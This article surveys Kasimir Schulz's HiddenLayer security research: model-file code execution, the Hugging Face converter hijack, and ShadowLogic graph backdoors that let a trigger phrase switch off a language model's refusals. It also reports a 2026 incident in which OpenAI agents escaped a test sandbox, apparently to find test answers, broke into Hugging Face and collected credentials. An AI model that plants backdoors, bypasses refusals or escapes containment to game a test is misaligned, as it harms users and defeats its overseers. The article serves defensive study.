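# Kasimir Schulz's HiddenLayer research on model backdoors and universal LLM jailbreaks

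## Kasimir Schulz's career, talks and view of AI security

Kasimir Schulz is Director of Security Research at HiddenLayer, a company in Austin, Texas, that sells AI security products. He looks for weaknesses in AI systems and the software around them. He previously worked at the cybersecurity company Trellix, where in 2022 he rediscovered a flaw in the programming language Python that had gone unfixed for 15 years. His co-authored work at HiddenLayer includes *Silent Sabotage*, about a service that converts files used to share AI models; ShadowLogic, which hides behaviour inside a model; Policy Puppetry, which gets chatbots to answer requests they should refuse; and TokenBreak, which gets harmful text past automatic filters.

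Schulz started with ordinary software bugs, and many of the problems that AI security researchers report are bugs of this kind in software that handles AI. Other problems are less familiar because a model's behaviour comes from training, and nobody can work it out simply by reading the model, as a programmer can with the instructions of a normal program.

### The tarfile flaw

Tar is an old format for packing many files into one archive, and Python comes with a module, tarfile, for unpacking them. The module used the file names in an archive without checking them, so a malicious archive could make a program write outside the folder it was unpacking into and overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. The flaw had been listed since 2007 as CVE-2007-4559 in the CVE catalogue, which gives each publicly known software vulnerability a number. Debian is a widely used version of Linux, and its tracking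 page for the flaw, *CVE-2007-4559*, lists the urgency for early Python packages as "unimportant".

According to TechRepublic's *350,000 open source projects at risk from Python vulnerability*, Schulz was an intern studying a different bug when he came across this one. The Trellix team at first thought it was a new vulnerability. In *Tarfile*, Trellix's post on the finding, Schulz noted that the flaw had an official severity score of only 6.8 out of 10, and reported that in most cases an attacker who could overwrite a file could also run code on the victim's machine. In one demonstration, a user imported a malicious data file into Spyder, a programming tool for scientists, and the attacker's code ran the next time Spyder opened.

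The well-known figure of roughly 350,000 vulnerable projects is an estimate. GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code, gave Trellix data on 2.87 million files that used tarfile, spread over about 588,000 projects. Trellix put the vulnerable share at 61%, and SecurityWeek explained that the total would be roughly 350,000 if that rate holds. The danger also varied by project. TechTarget's *15-year-old Python vulnerability poses supply chain threat* reported that 12% of the flaws were in web software, where a remote attack was very likely to work, and 17% were in AI and machine-learning projects, where an attacker would first have to trick somebody.

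Schulz called the flaw "a massive supply chain issue threatening infrastructure around the world". A supply-chain attack harms users by tampering with something they download and trust. Nobody had tampered with Python, but the flaw spread in a similar way, from a trusted component into the software that developers built on it. Doug McKee, who directed vulnerability research at Trellix, told TechTarget that every tutorial the team found through Google taught an unsafe way to unpack an archive. Schulz's colleague Charles McFarland added that AI coding assistants, which are trained on public code, were picking up the same mistake.

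The team wrote Creosote, a free scanner, to find the affected projects. It analyses the structure of a program's source code, looks for the two most common forms of the error and sorts its findings into three levels of confidence. Schulz and McFarland then led a campaign to repair projects in bulk. Their software copied each project, ran Creosote on it, prepared a corrected file and sent the owner a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept or reject. People checked the quality of the patches, and most of the other work was automated. When the campaign ended in early 2023, Trellix announced that it had "patched" 61,895 projects. It didn't say how many owners accepted the changes, so the number is best read as the number of projects offered a patch, a little over one in six of the estimated total.

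This sort of help drew complaints. In *Policies for tarfile.extractall, a.k.a. fixing CVE-2007-4559*, a discussion among Python developers, one participant wrote of "spamming the whole world with pull requests". The discussion also included complaints about silly bugs in the proposed change and a duplicate request to a project that had already closed the first. None of the complaints named Trellix, though the description fits its campaign.

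Python's developers made the lasting fix, after some resistance. Victor Stinner, one of the developers, had told TechTarget in 2022 that the behaviour was known and documented. An engineer at the software company Red Hat, who had a customer asking for a fix, opened the developers' discussion by arguing that warnings in documentation are not enough and that a dangerous operation should look dangerous. Python 3.12 introduced filters that restrict what an archive may do when a program unpacks it, and the developers added them to the older versions they still supported. The safer filter became the default in version 3.14. Python's *tarfile* documentation still includes a warning never to unpack an archive from an untrusted source without inspecting it first. The warning is justified because the new filter had a flaw, recorded in OSV's security advisory *PSF-2025-9* (2025), that let archives write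 outside the target folder, which the filter was meant to prevent.

How much Schulz's publicity influenced Python's developers is unclear, since the Red Hat engineer cited the customer's request as the reason for acting. But changing the default protected programs whose owners had never heard of the flaw, which pull requests could not have done.

### How people share and attack AI models

In AI, people often download and trust the model itself. A model consists largely of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model gives useful results. To keep or share a trained model, a developer saves it from the computer's memory to a model file, a step called serialization. Loading the file back is called deserialization. Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so many organisations download a model file that somebody else made. They may then fine-tune the model, which means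 training it further for a particular task.

Anyone who can alter a model file before others download it can attack all of them. The altered file might run a hostile program as soon as a victim loads it, and that damage doesn't depend on how well the model answers questions. Or the file might be harmless to load but contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. A bank's fraud detector with a backdoor would catch fraud as well as any other until a payment contained the trigger, and the bank's ordinary tests would show nothing wrong.

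An attacker with no access to the file can still choose the model's input. Companies train their chatbots to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons, and a jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what it was trained to refuse. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. The user is usually the attacker in a jailbreak but may be the victim of a prompt injection. For example, an assistant asked to summarise an email may follow an instruction that a stranger hid in it.

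### HiddenLayer and its business

HiddenLayer, founded in 2022, sells protection against most of these threats. According to SiliconANGLE's *As AI security concerns rise, HiddenLayer raises $100M and Huskeys bags $27M* (2026), its product checks models and the packages they depend on for tampering before a customer deploys them, runs trial attacks against them, and monitors live systems for prompt injection and attempts to steal a model.

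Schulz was a principal security researcher at HiddenLayer by August 2024. The conference programme of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, still gave him that title in spring 2025. BSides Las Vegas' *Kasimir Schulz* (2025), a speaker page for a conference that August, lists him as Director of Security Research, so he was probably promoted between the two conferences. HiddenLayer's research page, *Advancing the Science of AI Security*, shows him in a team that also has a Director of Adversarial Research, Jason Martin, so the company's output as a whole should not be credited to Schulz.

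On September 2, 2026, HiddenLayer (2026) announced a $100 million funding round led by the investment firm Delta-v Capital, with Microsoft's venture fund among the other investors. SecurityWeek's *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security* put the total raised at more than $155 million. HiddenLayer said that its annual recurring revenue had grown more than tenfold in a year, but did not give the starting figure. It also said that it had signed more than 50 new customers for its platform, including some in banking, insurance and the US defence and intelligence agencies. It also helps one of the leading developers of advanced AI models, which it did not name, secure more than 700 million weekly users. Much of the new money will go into products that monitor AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions such as writing and running code. The company argues that these products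 are needed because careful design alone cannot make AI trustworthy, and trust "has to be continuously tested and proven at runtime", that is, while the system is working.

HiddenLayer often recommends its own products at the end of its research, as is common among security companies. The company earns more when customers believe that models need external protection, though this does not make its findings false.

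### Talks and interviews

Schulz's conference biographies list appearances at Black Hat, a large security conference, and at FS-ISAC, a group financial firms use to share information about cyber threats. They don't name the talks, which are less well documented than some of his others.

On August 9, 2024, Schulz spoke with his colleagues Ryan Tracey and Tom Bonner at the AI Village, part of the DEF CON hacking conference, about home security cameras that use a small AI model to decide whether a moving object is a person. In their abstract, published in the AI Village's *2024 talks* (2024), they point out that an intruder once had to avoid causing any motion, but only has to avoid looking like a person if the camera sends alerts only for people. The speakers wanted to warn that AI built into devices is insecure and to show that known attack methods also work on a kind of model that the attackers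 have never seen before.

In *AI'll Be Watching You*, Tracey, Schulz and colleagues (2024) reported that printed pictures of other objects could push a Wyze camera's confidence that it saw a person below the 0.5 needed for an alert. But the method depended so much on distance and angle that they judged it unfit for a realistic attack. A flaw in the set-up process of the camera's ordinary software did give them full control. Wyze had already fixed that flaw in one camera, but the team found it again in the next model.

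Schulz explained the wider trade-off in SC Media's *AI trickery* (2024). Running AI on the device is "great for privacy", he said, because the owner's data never goes to a third party, but cheap devices seldom have enough computing power for robust AI. He returned to the subject that December on the podcast Hacked, in the episode *Hacking Security Camera AI* (2024). The episode description raises the question of whether a burglar can pass for a bird and mentions that something like a QR code can compromise a device. These are separate problems, because passing for a bird means fooling the model, while the QR code in the team's research exploited the set-up flaw and would have worked on a camera with no AI.

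By 2025 Schulz had turned to large language models, the kind behind chatbots. *Doors of AIpportunity*, his talk with HiddenLayer colleague Kenneth Yeung at OWASP Global AppSec EU on May 30 (Schulz and Yeung, 2025), divided the threats to these models into those from outsiders and those from insiders. Outsiders come in by the front door, through what they give the model to read. Insiders can plant hidden logic or a backdoor in the model itself, and so control its outputs or change its inputs. Schulz and Yeung also promised to show that someone with a copy of a model can permanently remove its refusals in minutes on an ordinary processor, which would let many more people carry out the attack than earlier methods, which took dozens of hours on several specialised chips.

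In August 2025, Schulz and Travis Smith ran a four-hour workshop at BSides Las Vegas for people new to red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The workshop was based on the idea that beginners can learn to find weaknesses in generative AI applications by attacking them.

Schulz's talk for the Responsible AI Summit in June 2026 was the most general of these talks. According to the Responsible AI Summit North America speaker page, *Kasimir Schulz*, it would examine why common defences fail instead of listing the usual attacks. According to the abstract, security teams rely on assumptions and controls that "do not hold up in real deployments", which leaves a gap between how safe a system seems and how it behaves.

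### Schulz's general claims

Schulz most often claims that the safeguards built into models are weak. The 2026 abstract calls them "brittle". At OWASP, Schulz and Yeung set out to teach their audience to make any language model say whatever they wanted. In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) wrote that safeguards "can be covertly bypassed" by someone who alters a model's computational graph, the list of operations it performs and the order in which data passes through them. This attack requires the ability to change the model file. If a company keeps its model on its own servers, the public poses little risk of such an attack, though its staff may pose one. A jailbreak requires only the ability to send the model prompts, so the claim that any model can be made to say anything is much broader and needs evidence from many models.

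Schulz's second complaint is "limited visibility once systems are in use", meaning that the people responsible for an AI system often cannot see what it is doing. He expects this to matter more as models become agents, because a small failure can then lead to actions in the world, spread to other systems or compound. This concern could easily lead to the view that something outside the model should check its inputs and outputs. The 2026 abstract includes only a promise to outline "what needs to change", while HiddenLayer's funding announcement promotes a specific remedy, runtime monitoring.

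Cyrus Nikolaidis and Faizan Ahmad of Meta reached a similar view of one part of the problem. They told the AI Village in 2024 that training a model to tell trusted from untrusted text is not enough, in most contexts, to stop prompt injection through outside material. They too were presenting a filter, although theirs was open source.

The bluntest statement about model files comes from Schulz's colleague Marta Janus. In *Malice in Chains*, a talk on supply-chain attacks, she set out to prove that attackers can exploit models "in the same way as any other software" and that users should treat them with the same caution. Schulz's statements are narrower. In 2022 he warned about a code library that everyone trusted, and in the ShadowLogic paper he and his co-authors warned that widely used ways of deploying models may let hidden backdoors through.

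## Security flaws reported in model files and machine-learning tools

Several popular model file formats can contain code as well as weights, and the code can run as soon as somebody loads the model. Most of the flaws that Schulz and his colleagues reported in 2024 come from this. The flaws were in software already in use, so its developers could check each report and then fix the problem or dispute it.

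### How loading a model can run code

Pickle, Python's built-in format for saved objects, is the best-known example. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object in memory. Some objects need more than stored values, so the format includes an instruction to call a function, which the file's creator chooses. An attacker can therefore add a call that runs a command on the victim's computer while Python loads the file. The model may still work normally afterwards.

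Data scientists like pickle because it saves almost any object with little effort. PyTorch, a popular library for building models, relies on it. In 2023, pickle was the most common format on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can download models and datasets.

Keras, another library, mostly stores a description of a model's layers and their weights. But developers can also write a layer as their own Python function, and Keras's older file format saves that function in the model file, so a model from a stranger can contain code that the stranger wrote. In *Malice in Chains*, Janus and two HiddenLayer colleagues listed both Keras files and pickle among the formats that attackers can hijack.

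Hugging Face created the safetensors format to remove this danger. A safetensors file contains a header that describes each block of weights, followed by the weights themselves, with no instructions for the loading program to run. In 2023 Hugging Face and two partners, including the AI research group EleutherAI, had the security firm Trail of Bits review the format. EleutherAI announced in *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* that the reviewers had found no critical flaw that would let an attacker run code. They did find that someone could add other data to the end of a valid file, so that two programs might read it as different models. Hugging Face changed its software to reject such files.

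Safetensors is now one of the most widely used formats for open models, according to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project*. Loading a safetensors file should not start a program, but the model in it can still have a backdoor, because a backdoor needs no executable code.

### Silent Sabotage

Hugging Face already hosted a huge number of PyTorch models, so it offered a free service to convert them. A user entered the name of a repository, which is a project's folder on the site. The service loaded the PyTorch file, saved its weights as safetensors and sent the result to the repository's owner as a pull request from an official account called SFconvertbot. Anyone could ask it to convert any public repository, including somebody else's.

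In February 2024 HiddenLayer reported that a malicious model could take over Hugging Face's Safetensors conversion service. The service was meant to make unsafe model files safe, but it had to load each file to convert it and did not restrict what the file could run. The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Vulnerability* (2024) names the researchers as Eoin Wickens and Kasimir Schulz. Their report, HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face*, is better known as *Silent Sabotage*, the first half of its title.

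Wickens and Schulz first tested a local copy of the converter. A check on the size of the converted file stopped their first attempt, but they bypassed it. They then submitted a malicious model to the live service, which produced a pull request as usual. In another test, code in their model made the computer running the service contact their server. An attacker's code could therefore run on the live service and send data out of it. HiddenLayer's report describes tests on both the local copy and the live service, although Security Boulevard's *Security Vulnerabilities Popping Up on Hugging Face’s AI Platform* (2024) reported that the researchers had used only a local copy.

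To test whether an attacker could keep control of the converter, the researchers built a small stand-in application on Hugging Face's hosting system. They replaced one of its functions while it was running, and the replacement was still in place after they reloaded the page. A similar change to the real converter would have let an attacker alter models that other people submitted later. HiddenLayer wrote that it had "proved" this. The test makes it likely, since the stand-in used the same hosting system, but the researchers didn't confirm it on the converter itself.

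The researchers also didn't take SFconvertbot's access key, though they probably could have. The converter's code showed where the program kept the key, and they knew that they could send data out. With the key, an attacker could have sent pull requests to any repository in the bot's name. The owners would still have had to accept the changes, but many probably would have, because the requests would have come from an official account and nobody can check a file of weights by eye.

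To convey the danger, HiddenLayer reported that the bot had made 42,657 contributions on the site. It also reported that, among the ten most downloaded models from Google and the ten most downloaded from Microsoft, those that had accepted a change from the bot had a combined 16,342,855 downloads in the previous month. These figures measure how far an attack could have spread. Nobody has shown that any of the bot's contributions was anything other than an ordinary conversion, and the number of downloads is not the number of users, since automated systems may fetch the same model many times. HiddenLayer identified no compromised model, and said it had found no sign of compromise in the one Google model it discussed in detail. The title of the company's press release, *Supply Chain Vulnerability Impacts Millions of Users on the Hugging Face Platform*, claims an effect on users that the research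 did not find.

HiddenLayer told Hugging Face about the problem before publishing, to give it time to close the service or add safeguards. Neither The Hacker News nor Security Boulevard included a reply from Hugging Face. The company had dealt with the same flaw before. Nine months earlier, Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023) had listed it in *Safetensors Library Security Assessment*, the full report of the Trail of Bits review. They described how an attacker could upload a malicious PyTorch model that runs code on Hugging Face's computers when the script converts it. They left the severity "undetermined" because they didn't know whether Hugging Face was running the script on its site. They advised the company to warn users at once and, in the longer term, either to switch on a PyTorch option that loads only weights or to remove the script.

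Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation message, and Trail of Bits marked the issue as resolved. The warning could help a person who ran the converter by hand, but the converter on the public service still loaded strangers' files in the unsafe way, and a warning could not protect the owners of the models. Wickens and Schulz showed that anyone on the internet could reach this known flaw, which answered the question the reviewers had left open.

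### The flaw in R

Two months later, Schulz and his colleague Kieran Evans reported a similar problem in R, a programming language for statistics. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, credits them both in its notice, *R Programming Language implementations are vulnerable to arbitrary code execution during deserialization* (2024). CERT/CC says people do not expect R's saved data files to run code when loaded.

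R can store a calculation in an object called a promise and run it only when a program needs the result. Evans and Schulz found that an attacker could hide a command in a promise inside a saved file. R ran the command when the user first referred to the loaded data, so the user could not inspect the data safely. The flaw, CVE-2024-27322, affected every version from 1.4.0 until the fix in 4.4.0, and the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *High-Severity Vulnerability in R Programming Language* (2024) gave its severity as 8.8 out of 10. CERT/CC notified R's developers on April 8, 2024. By April 19 they had a test version that blocked such files from loading, and R 4.4.0 was available when the flaw became public at the end of the month.

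HiddenLayer's *R-bitrary Code Execution* (2024) reported that more than 135,000 source files on GitHub mentioned one of the affected loading functions. It said that much of this code opened files from untrusted users, but gave no number. It also warned of supply-chain attacks, since R packages store data in the same format. The supply-chain warning is weaker because a package already contains code that its users mean to run, so anyone who can tamper with a package can attack its users without the flaw. The flaw would mainly have made the tampering harder to find.

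R's developers accepted the bug but disputed its importance. They told CERT/CC that the report was correct, and noted that any general-purpose language can run commands on the computer. They conceded that this flaw allowed it in a way "very much hidden from the user". In May, the R Core Team's *Statement on CVE-2024-27322* (2024) advised people to use only code and data from trusted sources, and rejected any "wider security implications associated with promises or serialization".

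A security specialist who blogs as hrbrmstr was harsher. *CVE-2024-27322 Should Never Have Been Assigned* (2024) called the behaviour known and expected, and accused a security vendor of seeking hype before a big industry conference. HiddenLayer can issue CVE numbers, and NVD's *CVE-2024-27322* (2024) lists it as the source of this entry, so the number was not an independent assessment of the bug. But hrbrmstr also warned that R data files were still "super risky" after the fix, and published a harmless example whose code runs when the user quits R. hrbrmstr and HiddenLayer therefore agree that a data file from a stranger can run code in R, which many people would not expect.

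### Flaws in machine-learning platforms

MLflow is an open-source platform where teams share machine-learning models, so one person can upload a model and a colleague can load it. HiddenLayer's *MLflow Vulnerability Report* (2024) credits Evans and Schulz with finding flaws that received ten CVE numbers, each with a severity score of 8.8. Nine of them stem from the same decision in different parts of the program, which used pickle or a close variant to load models from several libraries. The tenth concerned shared projects, whose settings could include a command that ran when the victim started the project. In every case the attacker had to get somebody to load a model or run a project.

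HiddenLayer first wrote to MLflow's developers on December 20, 2023, and they took about ten weeks to acknowledge the report. HiddenLayer kept writing to them and published its findings on June 4, 2024, with no fix to announce.

ClearML, a similar platform, responded much faster. HiddenLayer's *Machine Learning Operations* (2024), which names no individual researchers, described six flaws and thanked ClearML's developers for resolving them well within 90 days. One flaw again involved pickle, and allowed a file uploaded by one user to run code on the computer of another user who opened it. GCVE's *CVE-2024-24590* (2024) lists versions up to 1.14.2 as affected and reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, judged the technical impact to be "total". Other flaws made it easier to plant the file. For example, ClearML's file server didn't check who was sending it requests, so an outsider could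 replace a file that users already trusted. HiddenLayer's *Credentials Stored in Plaintext in MongoDB Instance* (2024) reported that 19% of the ClearML servers its researchers could reach over the internet had no login at all, despite warnings in ClearML's documentation.

The flaw that HiddenLayer reported in NeMo, NVIDIA's toolkit for building AI models, had a different source. NeMo stores a model's files in a tar archive, and HiddenLayer's *NVIDIA NeMo Vulnerability Report* (2024) traced the flaw to unsafe use of Python's tarfile module. Schulz had publicised the same mistake two years earlier at Trellix. HiddenLayer's advisory, *Unsafe extraction of NeMo archive leading to arbitrary file write* (2024), lists versions before r2.0.0rc0 as affected and rates the severity at 6.3, assuming limited harm. *CVE-2024-0129* (2024), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates it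 at 7.8 and includes running code among the possible results.

In all these tools, a file that looks like data to its user can control what the program does while loading it. Pickle and simple unpacking functions are convenient, and they are safe enough when programmers load files they made themselves, but they are dangerous when used on a stranger's file.

In February 2026, HiddenLayer reported that the text-analysis library Flair loaded models through pickle with PyTorch's weights-only protection turned off. Writing for CERT/CC that September, Kemerer (2026) described a function in a Hugging Face library that fetched code from a model's repository before checking whether the user trusted it. Prasanna Dabi, an outside researcher, had reported the flaw, and Hugging Face had not yet issued a patch.

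### Attacks on Hugging Face and its users

Harmful pickle files were already on Hugging Face when *Silent Sabotage* appeared. Security Boulevard reported that the security company JFrog had found about 100 malicious models among the more than 500,000 on the site. About 95% were PyTorch models and the rest used Keras. One of them tried to give an outsider remote control of the victim's computer. But *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, said that this model and many of the others seemed to come from a South Korean research network, so security researchers may have made them.

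HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), signed by the company's research team, described a criminal attack in May 2026 that used a fake copy of Privacy Filter, an OpenAI model. The attackers copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added an instruction to run a script. On Windows, the script installed a program that stole passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

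The fake reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer judged that the download count was almost certainly inflated, partly because nearly all the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names that looked computer-generated. Nobody knows how many people ran the script.

Like the attack Wickens and Schulz had warned about, this one exploited people's trust in a well-known name on Hugging Face. But the victims ran the attacker's program themselves, so the attack needed no flaw in a file format or converter, and storing the model as safetensors would not have protected them.

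The intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 was closer to *Silent Sabotage*. OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could find and exploit software flaws, and had turned off or reduced their usual safeguards. Working as an agent, the models broke out of the test environment and then into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes datasets and ran code on one of the company's computers. The agent then collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters of machines. Hugging Face closed both weaknesses and found no evidence of tampering with public models.

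The converter had failed in much the same way in 2024. In both cases, processing an outsider's file made a Hugging Face service run code. Wickens and Schulz had warned then that a service many people depend on should not run arbitrary code, even in an isolated environment. Unlike the agent, they had stopped before taking any credentials. However, the agent attacked through a dataset instead of a model file, and Hugging Face's account mentions neither pickle nor any flaw that HiddenLayer had reported.

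HiddenLayer's research team published its own analysis, *Dead Drops in Public* (2026), based on two public repositories where the agent had left its tools and stolen files. The team recovered 510 of the 544 items it had catalogued, including a working key to a cloud account that any visitor could have copied while it was valid. The material covers about eight and a half of the campaign's roughly 108 hours and contains no trace of the original break-in. It is therefore useful evidence of what the agent did once inside, but the comparison with the converter depends on Hugging Face's account.

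HiddenLayer's disclosures prove that the flaws existed, and the repairs to R and ClearML show that developers could fix them. The official records contain little information about how often attackers have exploited the flaws. CISA marked exploitation as "none" in MITRE's *CVE-2024-37052* (2024), the entry for one of the MLflow flaws, on the day HiddenLayer published. It marked the ClearML pickle flaw as having only a proof of concept, two days after publication. Neither label covers later attacks. Attackers may also have little need for such flaws if, as in May 2026, they can ask people to run a script.

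## ShadowLogic backdoors in a model's computational graph

ShadowLogic is a way to hide a backdoor in a model's computational graph. It runs no outside program, unlike the malicious model that Wickens and Schulz sent to Hugging Face's converter.

### What a computational graph is

A neural network turns an input into an answer through a long series of simple calculations. It might multiply an image's pixel values by some of its weights, add up the products, set any negative totals to zero and pass the results to the next step. The computational graph defines these steps and how they connect. Training changes the weights but normally leaves the graph as the developer designed it.

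Developers often train a model in PyTorch and then convert it to ONNX, a widely used open file format that stores the graph together with the weights. ONNX defines a standard set of operations so that different programs can run the same model. Because an ONNX file describes mathematical operations, loading it should not start a program on the victim's computer, as loading a pickle file can. But some of these operations compare numbers or choose between two results, so somebody who can edit the file can add a branch, an extra path that checks each input for a trigger. The branch replaces the model's answer if the trigger is present and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Adding the branch does not change the trained weights.

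Older backdoors usually came from training. In BadNets, a method that New York University researchers published in 2017, the attacker adds training examples that contain the trigger and have the wrong label. The model learns to connect the trigger with that label, and the backdoor is stored in its weights. The attacker needs some control over the training, and further training on clean data may weaken the connection.

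### The dog and the fish

In an October 2024 post for HiddenLayer, Eoin Wickens, Schulz and Tom Bonner described a method without these drawbacks. Their main example was ResNet, a common image classifier that sorts pictures into 1,000 classes. The altered model labelled a photograph of a German shepherd correctly, but labelled it "tench", a kind of fish, when the same photograph had a small red square in the top left corner.

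They showed results for 11 pictures, including dogs, a hammer and a geyser, each with and without the square. The altered model labelled all the plain pictures correctly and called every marked one a tench. The original model labelled both sets correctly, so the square alone did not cause the errors. Because the branch follows a fixed rule, 11 pictures are enough to show that the method works, but too few to show how often an ordinary photograph would trigger the branch by accident.

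In a second version, the branch changed the answer to "Pomeranian" whenever the model recognised a German shepherd, with no mark needed on the picture. This would be easier to catch, since any test that included German shepherds would show the error, while a test would reveal the first backdoor only if it happened to include the right shade of red.

The researchers also altered YOLO, a model that finds objects in video, so that it stopped reporting a person when a cup was in view. An intruder could carry such a trigger past a security camera, which links this work to Schulz's earlier research on cameras. The researchers reported no loss of performance but published no measurements.

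Their last target was Phi-3 Mini, a small language model from Microsoft. A trigger word caused the branch to replace the model's output with a sentence saying that it had been jailbroken and would follow all instructions. The branch did nothing else, and the post contains no evidence that the model would then answer a harmful request.

### Switching off a language model's refusals

Schulz and colleagues supplied that evidence a year later, in the paper they presented at a conference on machine learning for information security in October 2025. They altered two small language models so that a trigger phrase in the prompt switched off the models' refusals. They tested the models with harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection made for such tests. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced the intended result, rose from 0% to 62% for Phi-3 and to 70% for Meta's Llama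 3.2 3B. Answers took 1.2% longer, about 5 milliseconds on top of 400, which no user would notice.

The paper does not include the number of prompts or the method of judging success. Without the number of prompts, readers cannot tell whether the difference between 62% and 70% is due to chance, though a rise from zero to more than 60% is unlikely to be chance unless the test was tiny. The method of judging matters more, because if the researchers counted every reply that was not a refusal, their figures may include answers that were useless to an attacker.

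They also tested the altered models with the trigger present and compared them only with the originals. A hidden backdoor should leave the refusals in place when the trigger is absent, but the paper gives no success rate for that case, only the observation that ordinary answers looked the same as before. Tests on two small models also cannot establish the title's claim of backdoors in "any whitebox LLM", meaning any language model whose file the attacker has.

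Somebody who has a model's file can remove its refusals without a trigger. Schulz and Yeung had already promised to show how to do this permanently in minutes. The trigger matters when someone else deploys the model. A company could download the altered file, confirm that it refuses harmful requests and put it into a product, where anyone who knew the trigger phrase could get past the refusals. Even then, an attacker might get the same result from an ordinary jailbreak, so a backdoor in a camera or a fraud detector may be the more serious use of the method.

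### Whether fine-tuning removes the backdoor

A backdoor is much more dangerous if it survives fine-tuning. HiddenLayer claimed in its 2024 post that ShadowLogic backdoors "will persist through fine-tuning", but described no experiment. SecurityWeek's *ShadowLogic Attack Targets AI Model Graphs to Create Codeless Backdoors* repeated the claim as the company's finding. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, a survey from the Alan Turing Institute (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), went further and said that ShadowLogic had survived full retraining on ImageNet, a large set of labelled pictures, but the post it cites contains no such test.

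There was good reason to expect the claim to hold, at least for image models. Fine-tuning adjusts weights, and a branch made only of fixed operations has none. Two years before HiddenLayer's post, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues had tested the idea in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022). They built a backdoor into the design of an image model, trained the model on German traffic signs and then fine-tuned it on Belgian ones. The backdoor survived. A backdoor from BadNets-style training faded gradually, and one written directly into the weights disappeared after a single pass through the new data. They also discarded all the weights and retrained the model to recognise celebrities, and it still identified everybody as Will Smith when the trigger was present.

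Schulz's colleagues Ring and Divyanshu (2025) published HiddenLayer's own test in *Persistent Backdoors* in August 2025. They trained a small model to decide whether a picture contained a person, and made two copies with backdoors. In both, a red square was meant to make the model answer that nobody was there. One copy had an extra branch in its graph, and the other learned the trigger from mislabelled pictures. They then fine-tuned both copies on clean data.

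| Model | Accuracy on normal pictures | Score for the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| Graph backdoor | 76.8% | 100% |
| Graph backdoor after fine-tuning | 77.4% | 100% |
| Trained-in backdoor | 67.4% | 73.8% |
| Trained-in backdoor after fine-tuning | 77.3% | 35.7% |

The short fine-tuning run erased the trained-in backdoor. The backdoor's score fell to 35.7%, while the clean model scored 36.2%, presumably because it sometimes misses people even without a backdoor. Ring and Divyanshu understated this result when they wrote that the backdoor had "more than halved in efficacy" and that longer fine-tuning would weaken it further.

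The comparison still makes the graph backdoor look better than it should, because the trained-in backdoor was poor to begin with. It worked on less than three-quarters of the marked pictures and lowered the model's accuracy by more than nine points, which a careful buyer might have noticed. In the earlier tests by Bober-Irizar and colleagues, a BadNets backdoor left accuracy on normal pictures almost unchanged, at 81.2% compared with 81.4% without it.

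Ring and Divyanshu also put their branch into the PyTorch version of the model before fine-tuning. The backdoor then survived conversion to ONNX and to TensorRT, a format for NVIDIA's chips. This result applies to an attacker who publishes a model for others to develop further. It is less relevant to one who tampers with a finished ONNX file, since developers usually train a model before converting it.

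The evidence that these backdoors survive fine-tuning comes only from image models. Schulz and colleagues acknowledged that they had not fine-tuned their altered language models, called persistence "plausible" and asked for further study. The result might well be different for language models, because switching off refusals depends on how a particular model represents them internally, which fine-tuning can change, whereas a branch that always answers "tench" does not depend on the rest of the model. The trigger might still work after fine-tuning but have less effect.

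### Earlier backdoors of the same kind

In 2024 HiddenLayer called ShadowLogic a "novel method" and "a whole new class of model vulnerabilities", but in *DeepPayload* (2021), Li, Hua and colleagues had already added a conditional branch to finished image models without retraining them. The trigger was a physical object shown to the camera. For example, a trespasser could hold up the object and walk past a smart camera unreported. In tests with pictures from 30 users, the backdoor worked 93.5% of the time. It slowed the model by less than 2 milliseconds and lowered its accuracy by at most 1.4%. The researchers also examined 116 Android apps with AI models and found 54 whose models an attacker could easily replace.

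The following year, Bober-Irizar and colleagues introduced the term "architectural backdoor" for backdoors that are part of a model's design. Their version could disrupt the model's answers, but the attacker couldn't choose the wrong answer in advance, and it responded only to a single checkerboard pattern. *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) removed both limits eight months before HiddenLayer's post. It showed how to make a backdoor that responds to any trigger and how to add it after training with no loss of accuracy. It also argued mathematically that some of these backdoors survive any amount of retraining, because the altered model gives the attacker's output whatever its weights are.

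Given these three earlier works, the image examples were new mainly in their details. Neither HiddenLayer's 2024 post nor its 2025 paper cites any of the three. HiddenLayer has a better claim to novelty with language models, since the earlier work concerned image models and the 2024 post included Phi-3. But in May 2025, before HiddenLayer's paper appeared, Küchler, Petrov and colleagues put backdoors into the ONNX graphs of language models in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*. Companies often process several users' requests together to save computing power, and these backdoors let an attacker steal or replace the answers meant for other users in the same group. The new part of HiddenLayer's 2025 paper seems to be the hidden switch for refusals.

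### Access to the file

All these methods require an attacker who can alter the model file, and such an attacker could do other kinds of damage too. ShadowLogic is attractive to attackers because it needs no training data, uses very little computing power, and works in formats that many people consider safe. It doesn't carry over directly to safetensors, which stores no graph.

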